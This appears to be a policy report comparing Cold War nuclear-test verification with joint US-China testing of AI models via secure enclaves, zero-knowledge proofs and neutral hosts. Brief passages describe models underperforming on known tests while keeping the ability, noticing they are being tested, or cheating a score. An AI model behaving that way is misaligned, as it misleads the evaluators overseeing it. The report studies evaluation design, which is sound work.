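In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons larger than 150 kilotons underground. Each side had to check the other from a distance, largely by measuring the tremors from its tests, but the strength of those tremors depends on the rock as well as the bomb. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*, Presidents Ford, Carter and Reagan all maintained that remote methods could not show for certain whether a Soviet test was over the limit. The treaty went unratified for 16 years.

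The United States wanted to use a method called CORRTEX, which requires an electrical cable within 10 or 15 yards of the blast (Los Angeles Times, 1987). The cable runs down a hole beside the one that holds the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments track how far the shock has travelled by timing electrical pulses that reflect off the crushed end. In the simplest textbook model, the yield is proportional to R⁵/t², where R is the distance the shock has covered after time t.

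The estimated yield depends on the fifth power of the distance between the cable and the bomb, so a small error in distance causes a large error in yield. If the cable were 13 metres from the bomb and the inspectors thought it was 12, a 165-kiloton test would look like one of about 110, well inside the limit. The inspectors therefore needed exact measurements of the holes, and rock samples too, because the shock travels differently in different rock. Moscow preferred the seismic method, which did not put foreign equipment next to a bomb.

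The cable worried security officials because it also picks up electrical signals from the exploding weapon, which a specialist might use to work out how the weapon is built. Discover's *Testing Nuclear Weapons Is More Important Than Ever* describes Siegfried Hecker, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, in the Nevada control room beside seven top Soviet nuclear scientists, worrying about what would happen to America's deterrent if the bomb fizzled.

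The two governments decided to try both methods on real explosions. In May 1988 they agreed that both teams would attend each test with their own monitoring equipment, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*. That July the US Air Force loaded 130,000 pounds of CORRTEX equipment for the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, along with an 11-ton container of recording instruments, according to captions in the center's *JVE at Nevada Test Site*. The Nevada explosion followed on 17 August and the Soviet one in September. A White House statement, kept by the Reagan Library (1988), said the scientists would also discuss the results together.

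The Nevada test cost $25 million and was held only to demonstrate the monitors, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Nevada A-Blast Set*. By then, the visits had already produced intelligence. An American quoted in the article said the rock cores they had brought back were the first Soviet geological data they had ever seen.

That information remained useful after the visitors went home. A seismologist who knows the rock at a test site and the true size of one explosion there can reinterpret recordings of earlier explosions, so the joint test made the Americans' other sources more informative. A state hosting AI testers would see that as a drawback, but in this case both governments wanted it. When they later wrote permanent rules, they cited improving each side's remote monitoring as one reason for extra visits.

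The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment with the treaty's ratification in December 1990. That is plausible, since the dispute was about verification, but the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* points out that the experiment was itself a product of the thaw under Mikhail Gorbachev. A Soviet leader less interested in agreement might have had the same measurements and still refused to let inspectors return.

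### What the rules allowed

The two sides wrote their experience into a 1990 protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974), as the agreement on the 150-kiloton limit is known. For tests above 50 kilotons a visiting team could use cables, seismic instruments or both, which ended the argument over method. The rules for cables were very detailed:

- The host could examine every component of the visitors' equipment in advance. It had 45 days to reject anything that threatened its secrets or safety.
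- For a particular test, the visitors could send two identical sets in sealed containers. The host chose one for use and examined the other alone for up to 30 days. With the cables, the two sides first shuffled both sets together at random.
- Each cable had to carry an "anti-intrusiveness device", which cut off any signal unrelated to the size of the explosion. The host supplied it from types that both sides had approved, and both could test it. The host alone controlled its trigger once everyone had left the area.
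- The visitors could measure and look at the outside of the canister that held the bomb.
- The host's staff took the photographs, at the visitors' request and while they watched. The visitors could ask for another if a picture was no good.
- After the explosion the visitors made two identical copies of the data. The host picked one, and the visitors kept the other and no further data.
- The host could then examine the used equipment for another 30 days. If it wiped the memories, that did not count as damage.

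Letting the host choose which of the visitors' two sets of equipment to open protected both sides. Visitors who hid a listening device in one set could not know whether the host would open it. The host could not sabotage the unopened set, because it stayed sealed and the visitors could accompany it to the site.

Neither side got much practice with these rules, which applied only to tests held at least 200 days after the treaty took effect, from the end of June 1991. The Soviet Union had held its last nuclear test in October 1990, and the United States held its last in September 1992. The protocol shows what two suspicious governments were willing to sign, and the 1988 experiment shows that their scientists could work side by side, but neither shows how well the rules would have worked against a determined cheat over many years.

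### Cameras with a limit

The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, lasted much longer. Its members, including the United States and Russia, could fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory at about three days' notice. The treaty limited ordinary cameras to a resolution of 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a lorry. It limited infrared sensors to 50 centimetres and radar to 3 metres. An aircraft with a sharper camera had to fly higher to keep its pictures within the limit.

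Other members examined and certified each sensor before its first use. Bucknall and colleagues note that the observed country could also inspect the aircraft before a flight, or insist that the visitors use one of its own. The observed country's officers rode along, and other members could obtain copies of the pictures.

When Russia moved from film to digital cameras for its Open Skies Treaty flights, American military and intelligence chiefs objected that the new cameras would collect too much about US infrastructure. In September 2018 the United States refused to certify a new Russian aircraft, then changed its mind within weeks. It left the treaty in 2020 after accusing Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border, and Russia left the following year. By then anyone could buy satellite pictures almost as sharp as the treaty allowed, so the flights probably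 added little intelligence for a state that could afford them. The resolution limits seem to have worked, but each new sensor reopened the argument about spying, and AI test software changes much faster than aerial cameras.

### One light for each question

A warhead is harder to inspect than a missile base because almost any detailed measurement of it is secret. Plutonium gives off gamma rays whose energies show which isotopes it contains, and a full spectrum may reveal something about the warhead's design. To get around this, American, Russian and British laboratories have built prototypes of an information barrier, a shielded box containing a detector and a computer. The computer uses the measurement to check conditions that both sides have agreed on, such as whether the object contains plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade, and whether there is more than a certain amount.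 The inspector sees only a green or red light for each condition.

Three lights convey at most three bits of information, while the spectrum holds about 65,000 if the detector sorts gamma rays into 4,096 energy bands and stores 16 bits for each.

To protect the secret, both sides have to agree on the threshold for the amount of plutonium beforehand and leave it unchanged, because a series of yes-or-no answers can amount to a measurement. If inspectors could change the threshold and measure again, each answer would halve the range in which the true figure could lie, so ten measurements would narrow that range to about a thousandth of its original width.

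The host fears that the box will store or transmit the spectrum, while the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show green whatever is inside. To address both fears, the two sides can use the method from the nuclear test protocol, in which they build several identical boxes, choose one at random to use and take another apart. They can also test the box on a radioactive source that both know. The laboratories have demonstrated working devices, but no treaty has yet relied on one to confirm a real warhead. Inspectors under existing treaties have used simpler radiation detectors, mostly to confirm that an object was *not* a warhead.

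### Sharing locks and docking gear

Inspections check whether a rival is telling the truth. Governments have also wanted their rivals to have better safety equipment, which means deciding how much they can explain without revealing too much. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines this problem. One of its cases is the permissive action link, the coded lock on nuclear weapons that the United States explained to the Soviet Union.

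President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe in June 1962. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's top lawyer, described them in a public speech, and American officials wanted the Soviets to adopt them. A competent engineer could build one of the early locks from a general description, so sharing the idea didn't require anyone to visit a weapons plant.

Ding argues that this stops working as safety technology becomes more complex. Later locks were part of the weapon's internal electronics, so explaining the lock usefully also meant explaining the weapon. Complex equipment also depends on know-how that experts pass on in person, which takes trust and gives them more chances to say too much. In the 1990s the Clinton administration decided against giving the technology to China for fear of revealing too much about American weapons. China needed the locks for the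 same reasons the Soviet Union had, but the locks had become more complex. Relations with Beijing were also poor after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, so it is hard to say how much complexity alone influenced the decision.

AI safeguards vary in the same way. An American company could tell a Chinese one that it runs a separate filter over a model's answers about pathogens, and the Chinese engineers could build their own. If the Americans helped tune the Chinese filter, they would have to discuss which questions get past it, and probably look at the model's answers too.

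In the Apollo–Soyuz flight of July 1975, an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit. American critics worried that Soviet engineers would pick up technology and management methods. NASA answered that the exchange covered little beyond what the two craft needed for docking. The engineers agreed on the dimensions and behaviour of the docking gear, and each side built its own half. The cabins used different air at different pressures, so the Americans built a separate chamber where the crews could adjust. Neither side needed the designs of the other's engines or computers.

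The Soviets still had to disclose some information for safety reasons. Three cosmonauts had died on Soyuz 11 in 1971 when their cabin lost pressure, and NASA wanted to know why before it let Americans aboard a similar craft. Soviet engineers explained the fault and what they had changed. This was a concession, because the Soviet space programme normally kept its failures quiet, but the information helped NASA judge one risk and was of little use for building a better spacecraft. An agreement to exchange reports on AI accidents could aim for the same kind of detail.

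### The cases sceptics cite

American opponents of scientific exchange with China usually point to the Cox Report. A House committee chaired by Christopher Cox, a Republican congressman, published a declassified version in May 1999. The committee accused China of stealing information on seven American nuclear warheads, including the W-88, the most modern one on submarine missiles. It also warned that meetings between American and Chinese weapons scientists gave Chinese intelligence an opportunity.

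US intelligence agencies partly supported the charge in April 1999, when they assessed that spying had probably sped up China's work on future weapons. They added that Chinese scientists had also used publications, conferences and their own research, and that nobody could determine how much each source had contributed. That December, a group of scholars at Stanford, including the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky and the China specialist Alastair Iain Johnston, criticised the committee's report for factual errors, inflammatory language and conclusions that went beyond the evidence.

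The dates in particular make it hard to use the report as an argument against joint testing. The main evidence on the W-88 was a Chinese document dated 1988, six years before the two countries' weapons laboratories began their formal exchange in 1994. Individual scientists had visited each other since the late 1970s, so earlier contact could still have played a part. Suspicion fell on Wen Ho Lee, a scientist employed at Los Alamos rather than a foreign visitor. He pleaded guilty to a single count of mishandling secret data, and the judge apologised to him for the way the government had jailed him before trial.

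The laboratory exchange ended in 1999 anyway. It dealt with matters such as guarding and accounting for nuclear material, in which both countries had a stake, and the political damage came from a theft that nobody had traced to the exchange. A joint AI test would run the same risk. If an unrelated spy scandal broke during the test, critics in Congress would attack the test before finding out whether the testers were involved.

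Congress went further with space in 2011, when Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman from Virginia, added a clause to a spending law that barred NASA from using its money to work bilaterally with China or host official Chinese visitors. Congress has renewed the clause since, with an exception for activities that NASA, after consulting the FBI, certifies pose no risk of leaking technology to China. Wolf's reasons included human rights as well as spying.

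NASA staff at first applied the clause more widely than Wolf intended. In 2013 they turned Chinese researchers away from a conference on planets around other stars, and several American astronomers announced a boycott. Wolf wrote that his clause covered dealings with the Chinese government and its companies, not individual scientists, and NASA let them apply again. An engineer who can get in trouble only for allowing too much will tend to behave as NASA's staff did.

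It is hard to say what the Wolf Amendment has achieved. China has built its own space station and in 2024 brought back the first samples from the far side of the Moon, so the ban did not stop its programme. Supporters can reply that China might have gone faster with American help, and that any thefts the ban prevented would have left no record. For AI, the more practical lesson is that one paragraph in a spending law could forbid CAISI to test with any Chinese body, whatever the president had agreed.

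### What carries over to a model test

Some of the nuclear rules would work for AI with little change, and a few would work better.

| Rule for nuclear tests | Version for a model test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The host examines the visitors' equipment | The host reads the test software before it runs | Engineers may miss a well-hidden backdoor |
| The host opens a spare identical set | The host confirms that the software it runs is the copy it read | None to speak of; identical files are easy to check |
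| A device cuts off unrelated signals | The host releases only the agreed results | Testers may not know in advance which answers matter |
| Each side keeps the same data | Each side keeps the same log | A developer can train on the log |
| The host wipes the instruments | The host wipes the testers' computers | Testers remember what they saw |

The third row describes the most serious difficulty. The nuclear inspectors wanted one number, and an information barrier reveals only the answer to a question that both sides wrote down before anyone opened the box. This could work for some questions about AI. A light could show whether a model solves more than 20 of 50 hacking problems, for example, and engineers are working on digital versions of the barrier that could deliver such an answer. But testers also look for dangers they have not thought of. They read an odd answer, change the prompt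 and try again, and the surprising results are often the useful ones. An information barrier would hide those results.

A question agreed in advance also gives weaker evidence about a model than about a bomb. The Soviets could not train a warhead to give a lower reading on a CORRTEX cable, but a developer that knows the 50 problems can train its model to fail or refuse them while keeping the underlying ability. To prevent this, the testers would have to hold back the problems until the last moment, which would leave the host little time to check them for backdoors.

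A leak is much worse for an AI model than for a warhead because a model can be copied. A visitor who learned a secret about a warhead still needed plutonium, factories and years of work to build one, while a visitor who leaves with a model's weights has the model. A host can tolerate some loss from managed access at levels C and D, where testers see answers, but a single failure at level E could give away the whole model. The device in the cable is the most important part of the nuclear protocol at that level, and the closest AI equivalent is a cap on how much data can leave the machine.

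Copying also helps the host, because any damage the testers do stays in the copy. But the testers then have to worry that the copy they questioned may differ from the one the company sells. The teams in 1988 did not have this problem, because each watched the bomb go into the ground and measured that same bomb.

The nuclear rules were also slow. A visiting team had to give 30 days' notice before it first delivered equipment, and the host then had up to 45 days to approve it, so up to 75 days could pass before anyone measured anything. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights only 11 days after releasing the model. Under an AI agreement, the host would have to approve the testing software long before there was a particular model to test, and again whenever the testers improved their tools.

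The experiment may be the idea most worth borrowing. The two governments set off a bomb to find out whether their instruments agreed. The United States and China could run a similar test much more cheaply on a model whose weights are already public. Each side would bring its own hacking or biology tests, run them in front of the other, and compare scores. Neither would learn anything secret about the model, but each would see some of the other's methods, so it would be better to bring tests they had already published. If the scores disagreed as widely as the British and American results on o1 did, Washington and Beijing would find that out before they had to argue about a model that mattered.

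## Hardware and cryptography for testing without disclosure

A warhead inspector can accept a green light instead of a measurement because both sides have checked the device that displays it. Engineers have been building a similar device for AI models. It would hide the test questions from the model's owner and the model from the tester, while giving both good reason to believe the score.

In ordinary tests of closed models, usually either the tester sends its questions to the company, which could then train on them, or the company hands over its weights (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). Rival states also have to worry about what their questions reveal.

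Secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs could help rival states test AI together without disclosing secrets. Enclaves hide both sides' secrets, but both sides have to trust the hardware. Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics instead, but they hide only the model.

### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor that encrypts whatever it holds in memory and can prove to outsiders which program it is running. The chipmaker burns secret numbers into each processor during manufacture. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key for signing statements, and the chipmaker publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip.

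When an enclave starts, the chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip then signs a statement, called an attestation, that contains the hash and a new public key. Outsiders use the key to encrypt whatever they send, so that only that enclave can read it.

The fingerprint is useful only if both sides know which software it belongs to. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) recommends building the software from public source code in a way that always produces an identical file. Either side can then build it itself and compare fingerprints.

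Suppose a Chinese institute wants to put 500 secret biology questions to an American company's unreleased model. The test could go like this:

1. The two sides agree on a program that loads the model, asks the questions, marks the answers and releases only the total. Each side reads the code.
2. One side starts an enclave with this program in it. That gives it one special power, which is to switch the enclave off.
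3. Each side sends the enclave a random number and gets back an attestation that includes it, which rules out a replay of an old one. Each checks the fingerprint against its own copy.
4. If the fingerprints match, the company encrypts and sends its weights. The institute does the same with its questions and answer key.
5. Once both sides approve, the enclave decrypts the two parts inside its protected memory and runs the test.
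6. The enclave releases the total and shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) adds a final signed statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the questions and the program. The enclave publishes the statement in a public log, so the company can't later claim the score for a different model.

A company may not want to show a tester the code that runs its model. Trask and colleagues propose letting the company black out parts of the code. Software would then check that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, such as adding two grids of numbers. None of the listed functions can send data out.

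The two sides still have to trust several parties:

| Step | Whom they must trust | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the program | Their own engineers | A hidden instruction copies out a secret |
| Checking the attestation | The chipmaker, and whoever verifies the signature | An ordinary computer passes as an enclave |
| Loading the model | The company | It loads a weaker model than its best |
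| Loading the questions | The tester | A faulty answer key makes the model look better or worse |
| Running the test | Whoever can touch the machine | Someone reads the memory |

Reviewing the program can take a long time. When NCC Group (2025), a security firm, reviewed Google's Private AI Compute, a system that processes users' data in sealed machines, ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it. The review excluded the underlying AMD-based platform. Two rival governments would each want their own review, though they could reuse most of it from one test to the next.

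The attestation shows which weights the enclave tested, but not whether they belong to the company's best model. Open-weight models allow a partial check. If Moonshot tested a model this way before release, anyone could hash the published file and compare it with the hash in the log. For closed models, Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the company also serve its customers from enclaves, which would prove to each user that the answers come from the tested model. Every update would then need a new test.

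### Trials so far

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first trial between an AI company and a government institute, which took place in 2024. OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for using data without seeing it, ran the trial with Anthropic and UK AISI on an Nvidia H100, a graphics chip of the kind that runs large models. The trial used GPT-2, a small public model, in place of Anthropic's models and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's questions, so neither side risked anything secret.

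Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and computing the answers took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The trial showed that two organisations could complete the procedure, but the tester could see the model's architecture, which a company with a secret design would not accept.

Schnabl and colleagues used a somewhat larger model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to fit in an Amazon enclave that had no graphics chip. On 500 prompts from each of three standard tests, the enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip. Its multiple-choice accuracy was 51.4%, against 58.9%. Running the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as running the same model on an ordinary processor, and about 48 times as much as using the graphics chip. Most of the 48-fold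 difference came from the enclave's lack of a graphics chip, and they expected that an enclave with one would reduce it to perhaps fivefold.

The first trials with real secrets on both sides came in 2026. Google DeepMind let two outside groups test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model with unpublished weights. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used questions on weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards that the industry group MLCommons had never shown to any model. Singapore's safety institute used its own prompts to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the weights and Google could not see the questions or the answers.

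Trask and colleagues, who include staff from Google and the testing groups, gave no scores and did not measure the slowdown, but quoted an earlier Nvidia figure of under 5%. They also disclosed two gaps. Gemini needed some proprietary Google code that the testers could not inspect, and Google, which owned the model and ran the cloud, used its own services to sign and verify the attestation. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted it, but a Chinese institute testing an American model would have much less reason to accept it.

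The Google trial used a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, far too little for a 1-terabyte model. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the slowdown from confidential computing on a machine with eight newer chips, which together have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory. A model with 229 billion parameters ran 1 to 3% slower with the protections on. Standard software with poor settings lost 30 to 40% of its speed.

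The loss of speed was greater for short answers, at about 14% when the model wrote only 256 tokens per answer, so a multiple-choice test would probably run less efficiently than one with long worked solutions. Both researchers work for a company that sells this kind of computing, and they did not test whether the protection holds. They also did not measure models spread over several machines, where the protected mode blocks the fast direct link between graphics chips. Speed is therefore a minor obstacle for a model that fits on one machine, but it may be a bigger one for the largest models.

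American officials have some interest in the method. CAISI has described a collaboration with OpenMined on tests that protect the secrets of both developers and data owners.

### What zero-knowledge proofs add

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. To use one in a model test, the company first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint of its weights that it can't later match to different weights. The tester then sends a question, and the company returns the model's answer with a proof that running those weights on that question produces that answer.

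The proving software rewrites the model's calculation as a huge set of equations and combines them into a smaller number of polynomials, which the tester checks at random points. A false step makes the polynomials disagree almost everywhere, so the check almost certainly catches it. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) puts the chance of a false proof passing at about 3 × 10⁻³⁷ for a 32-layer model. Random numbers mixed into the proof keep the weights hidden.

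*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) showed how a developer could use such proofs to establish that a model with secret weights reached a stated score on a public set of questions. But the developer has to be able to see the questions. Wang's system has the same limit, because the company needs to read a question to run the model on it. A tester would therefore have to reveal any secret questions. The commitment at least stops the company from training the tested model on the questions after seeing them.

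Proofs would be most useful at level B, because neither side would have to trust the other's scores or put its weights on a foreign machine. But a proof could not show that a company used good prompts and tools or committed its best model.

Making the proofs is slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. Checking the proof took 2.4 seconds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compared published systems and found that proving took between 0.02 and 0.9 seconds per token. For the two systems with reported times for both proving and running the model, proving took 24 to about 1,000 times as long.

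The time needed to compute proofs has fallen quickly. *Sable* (2026) adjusts for model size and puts zkLLM at 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter and token, while a 2026 system called FlashProve needs 0.56. If a model used a trillion parameters for every token and wrote 500 answers of 1,000 tokens each, the proofs would take about 175 days on one graphics chip at zkLLM's rate. They would take a little over three days at FlashProve's rate, if that rate holds for a model so large. Some of the gain comes from better chips. Many large models use only part of their parameters for each token, which would shorten the time further.

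Three days is acceptable for a question-and-answer test, but hacking tests are much longer. UK AISI has allowed up to 2.5 million tokens for a single attempt at a task. An attempt that long would take about 16 days to prove at FlashProve's rate.

Methods that need less computation give up some of the guarantee. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes proving only randomly chosen layers and reports one run on a model with 70 billion parameters. A company that altered a single layer might escape notice with this method. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a scheme whose proofs take about 12 milliseconds to check, but they include some of the model's weights, which a company guarding them would dislike.

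### How much a result gives away

The number of possible results limits how much information a test result can reveal. A full list of passes and failures on 500 questions could take any of 2⁵⁰⁰ forms, so it carries up to 500 bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The total score can only be a whole number from 0 to 500, which gives 501 possibilities, so it carries at most log₂(501) ≈ 8.97 bits.

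| What the enclave releases | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| Whether the score passed an agreed threshold | 1 bit |
| The total score | 9 bits |
| Scores for ten subjects, 50 questions each | 57 bits |
| A pass or failure for every question | 500 bits |
| The answers themselves, 1,000 tokens each | 8.8 million bits |

The limit holds even if the tester's software is hostile. A program would need nearly 900 billion runs to smuggle out a 1-terabyte model through the total score, at 9 bits per run. But two runs could leak a small secret such as the model's width, which fits in about 14 bits, so the host still has to read the code. The host should also release every result at a fixed time, because a hostile program could send a signal through how long it takes.

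Repeated runs can also undo the protection. If a model scores 312 on the full set and 311 when the tester removes question 17, the model must have solved question 17, assuming it answers the same way each time. After 500 such runs, the tester would know every question the model solved. An agreement should therefore fix the number of runs and forbid changes to the questions between them.

Beijing might learn from even a one-bit test result that an unreleased American model can break into a well-defended network. An enclave therefore protects far better against theft and copying than against a rival learning what the model can do.

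A tester who sees only a total score of 300 out of 500 can't tell why the model failed the other 200 questions. It may not have known the answers, it may have refused to give them, or a broken tool may have stopped it. The tester also can't tell whether the failures were all in virology or spread evenly across subjects. METR (2024) published guidelines under which testers summarize every failed run and a third party checks their work by reading the transcripts. A total also hides cheating, where a model gets the right result in a way the test's designers did not intend, because it counts those runs as successes. CAISI advises testers to review transcripts for such cheating.

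CAISI used a formula to estimate how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged behind American models. Under that formula, once the results of other models have fixed the difficulty of each question, the total score gives as good an estimate of a model's ability as the full list of results. But the tester would need the list to know whether the estimate is sound. A model that fails easy questions and solves hard ones may be holding back, or its developer may have trained it on some of the answers.

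The two sides could learn more from the test without releasing much more information. The marking program could sort the results into correct answers, refusals, tool failures and wrong answers, and release only the four counts. About 21 million combinations of four counts add up to 500, so the counts reveal at most a little over 24 bits. The tester would then know whether to suspect the model or the tools, and the answers would not be released.

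### Whether rivals can trust the chips

The enclave trials used chips from American companies in American clouds. Trask and colleagues accept that the system's protection fails if the chipmaker mishandles the keys it uses to vouch for its chips. Someone with those keys could make an ordinary computer look like a sealed one. Beijing would have to believe that Washington could neither obtain the keys from Intel or AMD nor order the companies to use them. The lowest layers of software on the chips are also secret, so neither side can rebuild and check them.

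A Chinese enclave would only reverse the problem, since American companies would not send it their weights. Schnabl and colleagues considered running the same test on several makers' chips, so that each party could rely on whichever attestation it trusts. This would make a false score easier to catch, since a cheat would have to rig every machine. But every machine would also hold the weights and questions, so breaking one enclave would be enough to leak them.

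In October 2025 researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that breaks the enclaves themselves. The attacker puts a small device between a memory module and its slot and records the encrypted traffic. Because the processors encrypt the same data in the same memory location identically every time, the researchers could work out secret keys from the recordings. According to SecurityWeek, these included the keys that sign attestations on Intel and AMD processors. With them an attacker could also fake the protection on Nvidia's graphics chips.

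The attack takes about three minutes and also requires control of the machine's operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). Unmitigated Risk, a commentator's site, puts the cost of the equipment at about $1,000. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix. Trask and colleagues nevertheless wrote a year later that a cloud provider could not recover data by physically inspecting an enclave's memory.

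In a joint test between rivals, the side that houses the machine can reach it at any time and controls its operating system, whereas large cloud companies can tell customers that few people get near their servers. If a Chinese institute housed the machine, a successful attack could give it the American company's model. If the company housed it, a successful attack would give it the institute's questions, a much less serious loss. That is a reason to keep the machine with the model's owner, under the tester's watch, unless the two sides can agree on a neutral host.

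Some attacks don't need physical access. Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, which defeated one of AMD's protections through software in 2023, and HyperTheft, which extracted model weights in 2024. An attack can be fixed once it is discovered, but a spy agency could keep the ones it finds secret. A company has good reason to use an enclave alongside guards and a cap on outgoing data, but much less reason to rely on the enclave alone to protect its best weights in a rival's building.

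### Which tests suit a sealed machine

Enclaves suit fixed sets of questions that a program can mark. Multiple-choice questions about pathogens are the easiest case. Hacking challenges can also work, because a program can check whether the model found the secret file. However, the vulnerable server and the model's tools also have to fit inside the enclave. A test of safeguards can count how many of 500 harmful requests the model refuses. The company would have to load its separate filters too, because otherwise the test would leave out some of the safeguards in the product people use.

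Because the owner never sees the questions, the tester can use them again. A government could run the same 500 questions on each new model for years and compare the results, which helps with tests that take specialists months to write. It is less clear whether a government would risk its most sensitive questions this way. The American testers who built a copy of their own power grid for a Chinese model would want to hide it from the Chinese company, but the company might be able to open the machine running the test.

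Good elicitation is the hardest part of testing this way. The tester can't adjust the prompts in response to the model's answers, because the answers never leave the enclave, and both sides must approve each change to the code. If each approval took the 28 minutes of the 2024 trial, a hundred changes would take about 47 hours of joint meetings. Trask and colleagues also see legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

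Preparing on a model already on sale would help, and the agreed program can adapt somewhat on its own, for example by having a second model rewrite a failed prompt. But because the program is written in advance, it can adapt only to failures its authors expected.

In the Google trials, by contrast, the testers from AVERI decrypted and read the answers, which Google could not do. This makes the test much better, and it suits partners who mainly want to keep the questions secret. Between rivals, it would bring back the copying problem, because the tester would leave with the unreleased model's answers and the host would have no log to check for misuse.

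A sealed machine is unsuitable for open-ended probing. Testers searching for new ways past a model's safeguards learn from each refusal what to try next. Biologists have to read a laboratory plan to judge whether it would work, and testers have to read what a model wrote to tell whether it realised it was being tested. So the tester still needs to question the model directly, at level D, and the host has to decide which answers the tester may take home.

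## Neutral hosts and intermediaries

Whoever houses the machine in a joint test can tamper with it, and a tester who reads the answers can take them home. A neutral host would deny both rivals these opportunities. The host could be a place or an operator, but both sides must have access to it, neither may control it, and it must protect whatever it holds. There is no US–China test to study, so the evidence comes from scientific meetings, other kinds of inspection and one Cold War research institute.

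These conditions conflict. A country able to keep out both Chinese and American hackers probably has a capable intelligence service with ties to Beijing or Washington, while a country without such a service may be unable to protect anything.

### Venue, operator and holder

"Neutral host" can mean three different jobs, and one body need not do them all.

| Role | Work | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
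| Venue | Provides rooms, visas and a network | Who attended, and any machine left in the building |
| Operator | Runs the tests and marks the answers | The questions, the answers and the model's failures |
| Holder | Stores weights, questions or answer keys between tests | Everything in the store, in a single theft |

Providing the venue is the easiest job for a neutral host, since a government that can guard a summit can also guard a meeting of testers. The job is harder if a computer containing a model stays in the building overnight, because someone could open the computer.

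The operator has to be honest as well as discreet. It could pass answers to one side or lower a score by a few points, and neither government could easily detect this if only the operator had the transcripts.

The security risk of using a neutral host depends on what it stores. A host that held the weights of a leading closed model would be as attractive a target as the developer, and even the best-funded developers reportedly still fall short of the defences that RAND recommended against leading states. Test questions are much easier to guard, because a few hundred of them fit on a drive in a safe.

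Splitting the jobs among several organisations limits the damage from any one break-in. For example, Singapore could provide the rooms while a private group ran the tests and each government kept its answer key until the marking. The drawback is that more organisations would know about the test.

### Singapore

Singapore has done more than any other candidate to bring the two sides' AI researchers together. In April 2025 it gathered scientists from Chinese and Western companies and universities, who agreed on a list of research priorities called the Singapore Consensus. A second meeting followed on 18 and 19 May 2026. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, count more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and of Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei. Andrew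 Yao and Xue Lan sat on the steering committee. CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab, the two Chinese bodies that Elmgren and Guest recommended for work on evaluations, also sent people.

The contributors include staff of the British, Japanese and Korean institutes and the EU's AI Office, but nobody from CAISI, DeepSeek or Moonshot, and these gaps matter for testing. All of them took part as individuals, and the document describes itself as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document".

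Its argument for cooperation also does not extend to the hard case of unreleased closed models. Casper and Mindermann write that research on managing AI's risks is often in the common interest of competing companies and countries, "at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property". Unreleased closed models fall within those areas. The document lists secure infrastructure for evaluations among its research topics, so its contributors evidently did not consider the problem solved.

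Singapore also has some experience running tests. Its safety institute has helped lead a joint exercise with the United States and Britain, tested a Google model without seeing the weights, and worked with BAAI in Beijing. But these were separate projects, and the institute has not publicly tested one side's closed model on behalf of the other.

Beijing could still doubt Singapore's neutrality because Singapore belongs to the Network, buys American fighter aircraft and lets American warships use its naval base. American officials could also have doubts, since China is Singapore's largest trading partner in goods.

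### Switzerland and the United Nations

Switzerland has mostly served as a venue. Geneva hosted the 2024 AI talks and the May 2025 trade talks between Bessent and He Lifeng, who now chair the AI dialogue. Switzerland belongs to neither NATO nor the EU. Geneva also has mediators who know the subject, including the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, which had a contributor to the 2026 Singapore Consensus.

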